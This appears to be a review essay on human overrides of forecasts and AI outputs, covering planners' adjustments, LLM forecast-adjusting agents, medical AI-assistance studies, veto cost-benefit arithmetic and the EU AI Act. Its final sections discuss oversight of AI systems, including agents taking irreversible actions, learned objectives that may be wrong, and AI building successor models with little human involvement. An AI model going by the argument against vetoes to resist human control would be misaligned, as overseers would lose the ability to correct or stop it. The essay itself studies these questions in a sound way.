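This approach can easily go wrong. For the retailer's increases, a more elaborate correction that also used the latest sales and forecast error had a mean error of 27.8% on the records used to fit it, compared with 38.1% for the simpler version. But on the test records, its mean error was 35.7%, compared with 30.3% for the simpler version. Some of the patterns in planners' past errors evidently didn't last. In their introduction to a special issue on judgment, Fildes and colleagues report that the later pooled study of demand planning also found potential for removing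 systematic errors.

### Small changes and the case for a ban

Removing the smaller half of all changes brought little benefit. The mean error rose in three of the four groups and was almost unchanged in the fourth. The median error fell for increases, by 1.7 points at the manufacturers and 6.2 at the retailer, but rose slightly for cuts.

This conflicts somewhat with the usual advice to planners. Fildes and Goodwin, two of the researchers who made the comparison, tell forecasters that small adjustments are likely to waste time and may damage accuracy. They are right about the time, but the possible loss of accuracy is a weak reason to ban small adjustments, because the worst damage comes from large increases, which such a ban would still allow.

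A ban on small changes may also save less time than it seems to, because planners still have to look at a forecast before deciding that it needs at most a small change. And if the software rejects any change below 10%, a planner who wants to add 5% may add 10% instead.

### Asking for a reason

Fildes and colleagues also simulated the effect of preventing half of the changes that went in the wrong direction. The mean error of the manufacturers' increases would have fallen from 42.5% to 35.0%. A company can't do this directly, because it doesn't know which changes are wrong until the sales figures arrive. But planners might drop some of the worst changes if they had to justify them.

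Goodwin's *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) tested two requirements for overriding a statistical forecast, using series that special events sometimes disturbed. In one condition, the forecast stood unless participants explicitly asked to change it. In another, they had to record a reason for each change. Both led people to make better use of the statistical forecast and improved accuracy. Both are easy to introduce because people can still override the forecast.

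A third condition, in which participants stated the size of the adjustment instead of a whole new forecast, was less successful. This is a little surprising, because in theory people should do better when they estimate only what the model left out. One possible explanation is that they don't know what it left out.

Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies in their survey claimed to record the reasons for forecast adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three of the four had software with a notes feature, but planners used it so erratically that they couldn't use their notes to explain their own past changes.

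Requiring a written reason also does little to screen out bad overrides if any story is accepted, because a planner can look at a sales graph every month and find a story to fit it. Fildes and Goodwin repeat an example from Nassim Taleb. When news of Saddam Hussein's capture broke in December 2003, the price of US Treasury bonds rose, and Bloomberg News gave the capture as the explanation. Half an hour later the price fell, and Bloomberg gave the same explanation.

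Reasons are more useful if planners choose them from a fixed list, as Fildes and colleagues suggest, because the company can then apply Meehl's scorekeeping to reasons instead of people and count how often each kind is right. It might find that increases for a confirmed promotion usually go in the right direction, while those for "strong market" do no better than chance.

Splitting the information into parts also seems to help. In laboratory experiments reported in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (Sroginis, 2021), participants received sales data and written statements of unknown quality, some of them hype. They tended to react to the overly optimistic statements. When the software made them deal with each piece of information separately, they made fewer and smaller adjustments and forecast more accurately.

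### Planners who expect a correction

Fildes and colleagues warn that if a company corrects planners' forecasts automatically, the planners may put less effort into their judgments, or distort them to cancel the correction out. Suppose the statistical forecast is 100, the company applies 45% of every increase, and a planner wants a final forecast of 130. She enters 167, and the software applies 45% of the extra 67 units to reach 130. When the company next fits its correction, the best weight on her inflated changes will be only about 20%. If she notices, she can enter 248 to get 130 again.

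The working paper raises this as a possibility but reports no case of it. A company could discourage planners from inflating their numbers by judging them on what they enter, before any correction. The loss of effort is harder to prevent. A planner who spends an hour on the phone with a customer and then sees her 30 extra units cut to 13 has less reason to phone next month. Giving each planner a separate weight that rises as their record improves would restore some of the motivation, but few planners have long enough records for this.

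Goodwin (2002), in *Integrating management judgment and statistical methods to improve short-term forecasts*, reviews mechanical and voluntary ways of combining the two. He considers mechanical methods powerful but sees more promise in research on voluntary ones. *Expertise credibility of system forecasts and integration methods* (2017) found that free adjustment beat both the system forecasts and the other ways of combining judgment with them when the forecaster had high relative expertise and the system forecasts had low credibility and badly needed correcting.

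### Human knowledge as an input

Another approach is to let the person give the model information and have the model produce the forecast. The merchants at the spare-parts chain did roughly this when they changed the demand figures that an inventory algorithm used.

*Light-touch forecasting* presents a method designed around planners' main weakness, the size of their increases. Such a method could, for example, ask planners only to mark a forecast as too low, then use past data to set the size of the increase. Planners would then be unable to inflate an increase to offset an expected correction. The study's own method mainly saves time. It was about as accurate as more traditional methods with far less human involvement, and it cut planning time by 38% in an online experiment.

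Expert forecasts can improve a model that is already more accurate than the experts, as *Predictably Unpredictable?* shows with seasonal products from the bicycle maker Canyon. A machine-learning model that used only statistical features had an error 24% lower than the experts' own forecasts. Adding the experts' forecasts to the model reduced its error by a further 14%, to about 65% of the experts' error. An executive who saw only the first comparison might have disregarded the experts' forecasts and missed the further improvement.

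Using people's judgment as an input to the model, instead of letting them adjust its output, doesn't guarantee the most accurate forecast, because accuracy also depends on how the model uses that judgment. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, compared several methods in a laboratory experiment and a field study. Their own method, Human-Guided Learning, trains a model by repeatedly reweighting human judgments and the model's predictions. It was more accurate than free adjustment, statistical correction, averaging and simply entering the judgment as another variable. It did about as well as a similar method, Integrative Judgment Learning, or sometimes better.

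Health-clinic planners usually forecast contraceptive demand as a single number, but officials trying to prevent shortages want to know how high demand might go. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, designed for data from Côte d'Ivoire, that combines the planners' numbers with a model's range of probabilities. Planners would then not need to pad their forecasts for safety, because officials could read the safety margin from the range.

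People can misuse inputs just as they misuse overrides. At a British retailer that Sroginis studied, planners could add variables for special events to the forecasting model. They could identify important events, but they were inconsistent and added variables far too often. This kind of false exception does more lasting damage than a single bad adjustment because the variable stays in the model and can affect many products.

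### How much involvement, and where

Revilla and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence on how much people should intervene. They randomly assigned each product to one of their three levels of human involvement for 50 weeks. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience and didn't know about the experimental conditions. At the higher levels, they could correct intermediate figures, such as the share of demand going to each distribution centre or the balance between the supplier's forecast and the retailer's.

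They found that people helped most when forecasting far ahead under low uncertainty, while automation did best over short, uncertain periods, roughly as they had predicted. Over short periods, people react to the latest movement, which is mostly noise. Over longer periods, people pay more attention to the long-run average and can use what they know about a product's life cycle. They can also recognise a real departure from the usual pattern more easily when the product is established.

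The software already received scheduled promotions and the retailer's own demand signals, so the forecasters had less private information than most planners. That makes their success with long-range forecasts more impressive. But the analysis used only the final week, in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted retail in China and elsewhere, and a different week might have given a different pattern. People who intervene at every step also do many things at once, and we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped.

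### Language models that adjust the forecast

In 2026 several research groups used a language model in place of the planner. A conventional model produces the baseline forecast, and the language model adjusts it or leaves it unchanged based on calendars, event descriptions or weather data.

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, from the travel company Trip.com, describes an agent that can edit only a separate final forecast, not past sales or the baseline. It must record its evidence and a level of confidence for every edit. To avoid counting an event twice, it is instructed to leave the forecast alone if the baseline already reflects that event.

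The researchers tested the method on daily ticket sales for a Chinese air route around the Spring Festival of 2026. The baseline model did not account for the holiday and forecast between 842 and 1,449 units a day. The agent looked up the previous year's festival, which had fallen on different dates, found that sales had dropped to about 350 to 520, and replaced the forecast day by day. The mean percentage error during the holiday fell from 263% to 33%. Prophet, an older statistical model that had holiday information, had an error of 156%.

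This result is striking, but it comes from a single route and a baseline that was about as bad as it could be. Over a longer test of 126 days, the agent's average error in units was slightly larger than Prophet's, although the agent did better within each holiday. The Spring Festival also comes every year. A planner who cut the baseline for it would have scored very well on forecast value added, but only because the model didn't include the holiday calendar.

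*ReasonCast* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 15,696 product categories at Alibaba, measuring total forecast error as a percentage of total sales. For the categories most sensitive to holidays, the error was 55.4% with the baseline model and 39.1% with the full system. Tuning the baseline on Alibaba's own data, without a language model, reduced the error to 42.4%, so ordinary tuning could achieve most of the improvement.

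### From broken-leg cue to ordinary input

A language model that reads the marketing calendar turns some of the planner's private information into an ordinary input. But once the information is in a regular numerical form, a language model may not be the best way to use it. In *JudgeCast*, Kwon, Jeong and Lee (2026) had a language model rate the effect of each outside factor on a scale from strongly downward to strongly upward, and then choose the size of the adjustment. On Nordic electricity prices, this reduced the mean squared error from 25.1 to 19.7. Giving the same factors directly to the forecasting model reduced it to 15.9.

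The language model became more accurate than the direct method when the data were unreliable. After Kwon and colleagues shifted one of the factors by 12 hours, the direct method's error rose to 25.0, while the language model's rose only to 21.5. On three other tasks, direct input made the forecasts worse than no input, but the language model still improved them. So the language model seems most useful when information is too messy for a conventional model but already in writing.

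These studies tested holidays, sales events, weather and electricity loads, all of which recur. They don't show how often an agent would recognise a real broken leg, meaning a decisive fact with no precedent, or how often it would mistake a trivial fact for one. Language models have much of the common knowledge that people rely on in such a case, so one that reads the doctor's note should be able to put the chance of a cinema visit near zero. But it can't use the information if the doctor only mentions the leg in conversation and nobody writes it down.

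### False exceptions by machine

Agents sometimes mistake ordinary periods for exceptions. When Yang and colleagues made their system use event information in periods of stable sales, the error rose from 7.9% to 9.6%. When the agent was allowed not to intervene, it didn't, and the error stayed at 7.9%. This is encouraging, but only two of the 15 test periods were stable. A fixed rule required the agent to intervene during holidays and major sales, so the designers had already made the most important decisions about what counts as an exception.

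With an untrained language model, the event information made 23.6% of forecasts worse. After training that rewarded accuracy and penalised harm, the share fell to 15.1%. For human planners it is around half, but the comparison favours the language model because the planners forecast single products instead of whole categories and mostly had no such obvious events to work with.

An agent can also be wrong because its information is wrong. When Yang and colleagues reversed the event descriptions, so that good news became bad news, the error rose in 13 of the 15 periods, by more than 25 points in the worst period. A planner who hears an exaggerated rumour from the marketing department has the same problem.

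An agent doesn't automatically learn restraint from a record of past cases. Kwon and colleagues gave theirs a record of its earlier adjustments, and on some datasets the forecasts got worse. Keeping only the adjustments that had helped, much as a clinician might remember only his successes, was not reliable either. On retail sales data, it raised the squared error by 59% compared with having no memory. The successful method was to review each case once the outcome was known, generate four alternative judgments, and keep the best one only if it would have beaten the baseline. This reduced the squared error by an average of 12% compared with no memory.

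Earlier models had a strong tendency to chase noise. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), GPT-4o moved its stock order towards the latest demand in 82.5% to 100% of rounds in one condition, depending on the size of the last error. People in the same kind of task left their orders unchanged more than 60% of the time, even after large errors. If demand varies at random around a fixed average, the people were closer to the right policy. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) asked language models to spot deliberately spoiled forecasts, and a human evaluator beat every model in every category. On the hardest test, the person scored 0.97 out of 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.88. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current agents.

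In a more recent example from *CastWorld* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash forecast a week of requests to New York's 311 service line from 28 days of data. The agent checked the calendar and the weather, found only a weak link between rainfall and requests, and made no correction for rain. Many human planners would have been tempted to make one. The agent raised its Monday forecast to fit the weekly pattern, and its final forecast had an error about 10% lower than its initial one. This is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration.

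One practical advantage of an agent over a planner is that a company can test it on thousands of past forecasts before letting it change a live one, provided it sees only what was known at the time. The company can then measure how often the agent intervenes in ordinary weeks and how much harm those interventions do, which would take years to learn about a new planner.

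## What the evidence implies for human vetoes over AI outputs

Companies and governments often let a person block what an AI system proposes. The record of human overrides suggests a simple argument against this:

1. When researchers have measured overrides, people have usually made the results less accurate.
2. The outputs of AI systems resemble the forecasts in those studies.
3. Human vetoes over AI outputs will therefore usually make the results less accurate.

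People who override a statistical rule tend to make yes-or-no decisions worse, since most bail judges and most clinicians did worse than the rule they departed from. The case against overrides is weaker for numerical forecasts, which planners often improved by lowering them. A veto is a yes-or-no decision, so the evidence from judges and clinicians is more relevant. But vetoes do harm only on average. Merchants' vetoes of product removals lost money overall but made money on new products.

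The second premise is more doubtful, because AI systems now do many things besides forecasting.

### How closely AI outputs resemble the forecasts studied

Routine AI predictions closely resemble the statistical forecasts in research on overrides. A hospital model that analyzes thousands of scans a month makes the same kind of prediction each time, and the hospital eventually finds out whether most of those predictions were correct. It can therefore measure how often the model is right and how often doctors are right when they reject its output. The same is largely true of an AI agent that uses a language model to adjust sales forecasts within set limits. The argument against vetoes mostly holds for outputs like these.

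The evidence from forecasting is much harder to apply to open-ended actions. Suppose an agent that manages a company's files proposes to delete an old database to cut storage costs. Nobody has a record of 1,000 similar deletions, so it isn't clear what calling the agent 95% accurate would mean. The manager who reviews the proposal may know that the database holds the only copy of some records the auditors want. That is a broken-leg cue, and such cues are probably more common here than in forecasting, because people's instructions leave out most of what they know and want.

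The reviewer can also be in a worse position than a forecaster. If the agent proposes changes to 3,000 lines of code, a manager who can't follow them may approve everything or block whatever looks unfamiliar. The forecasting studies provide little evidence of how often either would happen.

The argument also fails if the system has the wrong objective. Suppose a hospital trains a model to shorten patients' stays, and the model recommends discharging a man who has nobody at home to look after him. A doctor would be right to block the discharge, even though doing so makes the results worse by the model's measure.

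With more powerful systems, even the developers may not know what objective the system has learned. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. A good record is less reassuring when the objective is unknown, because it may come only from situations where the right and wrong objectives lead to the same behaviour. Even if future situations resemble past ones, 1,000 outputs without a serious failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

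### When a veto is worth having

Accuracy is a poor test of a veto if bad outputs do much more harm than good outputs do good. A veto pays if

bad-output rate × detection rate × harm avoided > good-output rate × false-veto rate × benefit lost + cost of review

The detection rate is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer blocks, the false-veto rate is the share of good outputs she blocks, and the cost of review is the cost of reviewing one output.

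Suppose 0.5% of outputs are bad, and the reviewer blocks 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, she blocks 30 of the 50 bad ones and about 498 good ones. If a bad output does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, she prevents harm equal to the benefit of 3,000 good outputs and loses the benefit of 498. The veto is then worthwhile unless the burden of reviewing the 10,000 outputs outweighs the benefit of about 2,500 good ones. If the harm is only 5 times the benefit, she prevents harm equal to the benefit of 150 good outputs and still loses the benefit of 498, so the veto does more harm than good even before counting her time. Without counting her time, the veto breaks even when the harm is about 17 times the benefit.

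Only about 6% of her vetoes are right in either case. If the company judged her by that figure, it would abolish the veto in both cases, even though it is valuable in the first.

The table shows the ratio of harm to benefit at which the veto breaks even before review costs, assuming the reviewer detects 60% of bad outputs.

| Share of outputs that are bad | 1% of good outputs blocked | 5% blocked | 10% blocked |
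|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 | 83 | 167 |
| 0.5% | 3.3 | 17 | 33 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

As an AI system improves, a veto over all its outputs becomes harder to justify unless reviewers block fewer good outputs or the remaining failures are more serious.

What happens after a veto also matters. If a veto only sends an action to a second person, and the delay reduces a good action's benefit by a tenth, the break-even point in the example falls from 17 to 1.7. If blocking a treatment leaves a patient with no treatment at all, the lost benefit may be very large.

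A company can also limit the veto to the outputs most likely to be bad. Suppose that irreversible actions make up a tenth of the outputs but include half of the bad ones. If 2.5% of these actions are bad, the break-even point is about 3 instead of 17, and the company reviews only a tenth of the outputs.

The harm in the condition is the average for the bad outputs that the reviewer catches, which may be much lower than the average for all bad outputs. Suppose 99 bad outputs in 100 each do about as much harm as a good output does good, and the other is a disaster that does 10,000 times as much harm. The average harm is then about 101 times the benefit of a good output. But if the reviewer recognises only the ordinary failures, the average harm she prevents is about equal to that benefit, and the veto isn't worth having.

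### Experiments on people working with AI

The detection and false-veto rates have to come from studies of people who see an AI system's output and then decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

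The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. If people did better, the combination beat both, scoring an average of 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. If the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance to an average of 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone. One set of experiments in the review used the same method for different tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and the combination reached 69%. For identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%.

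Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, the human contribution should shrink as AI systems overtake people at more tasks. The systems in their review are all old now. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

Some evidence supports treating open-ended work differently. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations in tasks with a fixed set of options but gained 0.19 in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically clear. Creating a text with an AI system is also quite different from approving its actions.

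Later medical studies show more directly how often people reject good outputs. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 eardrum images, then diagnose them again three months later with an AI system's predictions. The AI alone diagnosed 95% of the images correctly. Its predictions raised the accuracy of junior residents from 54% to 87%, of senior residents from 65% to 94%, and of professors from 79% to 90%.

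The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's prediction in 499 of the 1,300 readings. When they then accepted the prediction, in 395 readings, 95.9% of their final diagnoses were right, compared with 31.7% in the 104 readings where they rejected it. The professors rejected it most often, in about a third of their disagreements, and ended up less accurate than the senior residents. The baseball experts made the same mistake when they ignored a good rule and did worse than novices.

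A rough estimate from the published figures puts the clinicians' detection rate at about 51% and their false-veto rate at about 8%. The AI was wrong on 5 images, which accounted for 65 readings, and the clinicians reached the right diagnosis in about 33 of them. In the 1,235 readings where the AI was right, they ended up with a wrong diagnosis about 97 times. Letting them overrule the AI would be worthwhile only if correcting one of its errors were worth at least about three times as much as keeping one of its correct diagnoses.

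*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar ratio for Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, and made a correct diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion in only about 5%. That is about three harmful rejections for every useful one. The rejections could still be worthwhile overall if the useful ones catch cancers and the harmful ones lead to extra biopsies, but the ratio alone doesn't show which kind of error the examiners made.

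Neither study fairly tests whether clinicians can recognise a real exception. The ear specialists saw only the image given to the AI, could not question the patient, and typically spent three seconds on each image. Yi and colleagues had also removed every image on which two experts disagreed, which excluded the hardest cases.

People also accept many bad outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. At a detection rate of 20%, the break-even point in the main example rises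 from 17 to about 50.

Some of this apparent deference isn't caused by the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's diagnosis was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them, or 57%. Among doctors who couldn't see the AI's diagnosis, 40% made the same error, and the difference was not statistically significant. Whether reviewers defer to the AI or would have made the same mistake alone, they won't veto its error. Training them to be less deferential wouldn't prevent the mistakes they would have made without the AI.

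People don't reliably veto AI recommendations they doubt, either. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice but relied little on AI overall. The dermatologists were judging images in their own specialty, which may explain their confidence in their own judgment.

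Doctors can also miss the benefit of an AI system without formally rejecting its output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

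Evidence from outside medicine suggests that better AI can make people less attentive. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a 2026 study of recruiting, cites an experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. This matters for vetoes because the experiments contain far more errors than a good system would make. If improvement cuts the share of bad outputs from 5% to 0.5%, and inattention cuts the share of those a reviewer catches from 60% to 30%, the reviewer will stop 15 bad outputs in 10,000 instead of 300.

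There is less evidence from real courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence on when overriding them helps.

### How incentives weaken a veto

Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on the harm to everyone affected, but a reviewer may pay more attention to how a mistake would affect her personally. Albright studied a change in Kentucky that shows how a recommendation can alter those personal consequences. Court officers there could already tell judges whether a defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. The risk calculation stayed the same. Judges could still reject the recommendation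 by giving a reason as short as "flight risk" over the phone.

Lenient decisions rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk cases, although the recommendation should have changed very little if it only informed judges about risk. Part of the rise could be due to information, because the law also required officers to report the risk level, which judges had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases close to the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges can't have learned much about them from the risk level.

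Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Judges' mistakes come to light only when they release someone, so they have a personal reason to be harsh. Albright says in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) that after the law changed, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, in which case a recommendation from a software company would have less effect.

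An AI system's approval could protect a reviewer from blame in the same way. Suppose a bad output does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good. The reviewer should then block any output with more than about a 1% chance of being bad. But if 95% of the blame for a bad output falls on the AI's recommendation, while she bears the full blame for blocking a good one, she will act as if the harm were only 5 times the benefit and block only outputs with more than about a 17% chance of being bad. Even if she judges the risk perfectly, she will approve outputs with a risk between 1% and 17%, which are most of the outputs the veto was meant to stop.

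If a system recommends caution, a person who overrides it to be more lenient takes on extra blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime, partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. If the system recommends going ahead and nobody records the benefits lost to vetoes, a nervous reviewer can block far too much without facing consequences.

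The effect of a recommendation may not last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that Kentucky's judges first adjusted to the risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. It also says that real oversight requires reviewers to know they are allowed to override the system and to train on cases in which it is known to be wrong. Overriding it should not hurt their careers when managers measure how many cases they complete. This last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because a careful review takes longer than an approval.

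### Reasons for a veto that don't depend on accuracy

A person can reasonably want a human to have the final say even if this leads to more mistakes. One reason is that people can hold an official accountable in ways they can't with a model. If a court detains someone or an agency stops a family's benefits, the people affected can ask the official for reasons and challenge them, and voters or superiors can remove an official who decides badly.

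Another reason for human vetoes is legitimacy. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains that the public expects judges, teachers and social workers to treat people consistently and also to respond to individual circumstances. These aims conflict, and no balance between them is objectively correct. An algorithm applies rules consistently but can't adapt to situations its designers didn't foresee. People also tend to see algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones and to find being judged by an algorithm dehumanizing.

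A veto can also help correct a system's aims. In Kentucky, about 90% of cases had low or moderate risk scores, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match existing practice, the state would have recommended leniency for scores below 4, but it chose scores below 14. The predictions are the same with either cutoff, so we can't use accuracy to decide which is better. The choice depends on how many people the state is willing to detain to prevent a given amount of crime.

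Vetoing individual cases is a poor way to correct a rule's aim. If half of Kentucky's judges thought the cutoff too lenient and overrode it, a defendant's freedom would depend on which judge was on duty. A wrong aim, like a change of regime, affects every case, so it is better to change the rule for everyone. Vetoes are still useful as a warning, because legislators who see judges repeatedly reject the same kind of recommendation have good reason to review the cutoff.

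All these reasons apply only if the reviewer actually makes a decision. If she approves each output after three seconds, the person affected can blame her, but nobody has considered the case.

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents from around the world that address human oversight of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, a restriction an agency can get around by having an employee sign off. Fourteen emphasize that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green's main criticism is that all 41 rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, when the vast majority of research suggests that people can't do so reliably.

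Green cites a live facial recognition system in London whose matches police officers were supposed to check. The officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. But staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Green thinks that ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets the agency and the vendor pass the blame to a junior employee. Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify the decision in writing and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

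This is a convincing answer for routine decisions, since an agency can easily test reviewers on past cases, including some that the algorithm got wrong. It is less helpful for rare disasters and novel actions, which have few past cases. The evidence also supports a ban on relying on human review more strongly than a ban on AI advice. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did considerably better than people alone, so an agency that must leave the decision to a person may still gain from the advice.

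### Legal and political demands for human control

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, although the rule doesn't apply yet. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

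The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or policing, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

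Part of Green's criticism applies to Article 14, which requires that people be able to override a system but sets no standard for how often they should be right or how many errors they should catch. Warning reviewers about automation bias may not help much, since the nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations despite trusting them less. Article 14 does say oversight should be proportionate to the risk, which leaves room to concentrate reviews where the harm is greatest.

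The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer improves detection but also adds false vetoes. In the earlier example, two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of bad outputs would together catch 84%, but the share of good outputs blocked would rise from 5% to nearly 10%. Adding the second reviewer is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad output is at least 39 times the benefit of a good one. The harm of a wrongful arrest may well be that large. However, two officers who see the same convincing but false match are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the improvement in detection would be smaller.

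Political demands go further than a veto over AI outputs. On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and to step in (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also wants companies to disclose risks, independent experts to check how developers manage them, and elected governments to shape the technology's future.

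Burnham's main worry was AI that builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), he quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute says that companies already use AI to build their next models and that how far this will go is highly uncertain. The research on overrides has little bearing on whether people should keep control over that process, because nobody has a long record of comparable cases, the system's objective may be wrong, and a mistake could be impossible to reverse. The research is more relevant to how they should keep it. A person who approves thousands of a system's outputs a day will probably miss many of the bad ones, so control has to include decisions about which systems to build, what they may do without approval and when to shut them down.
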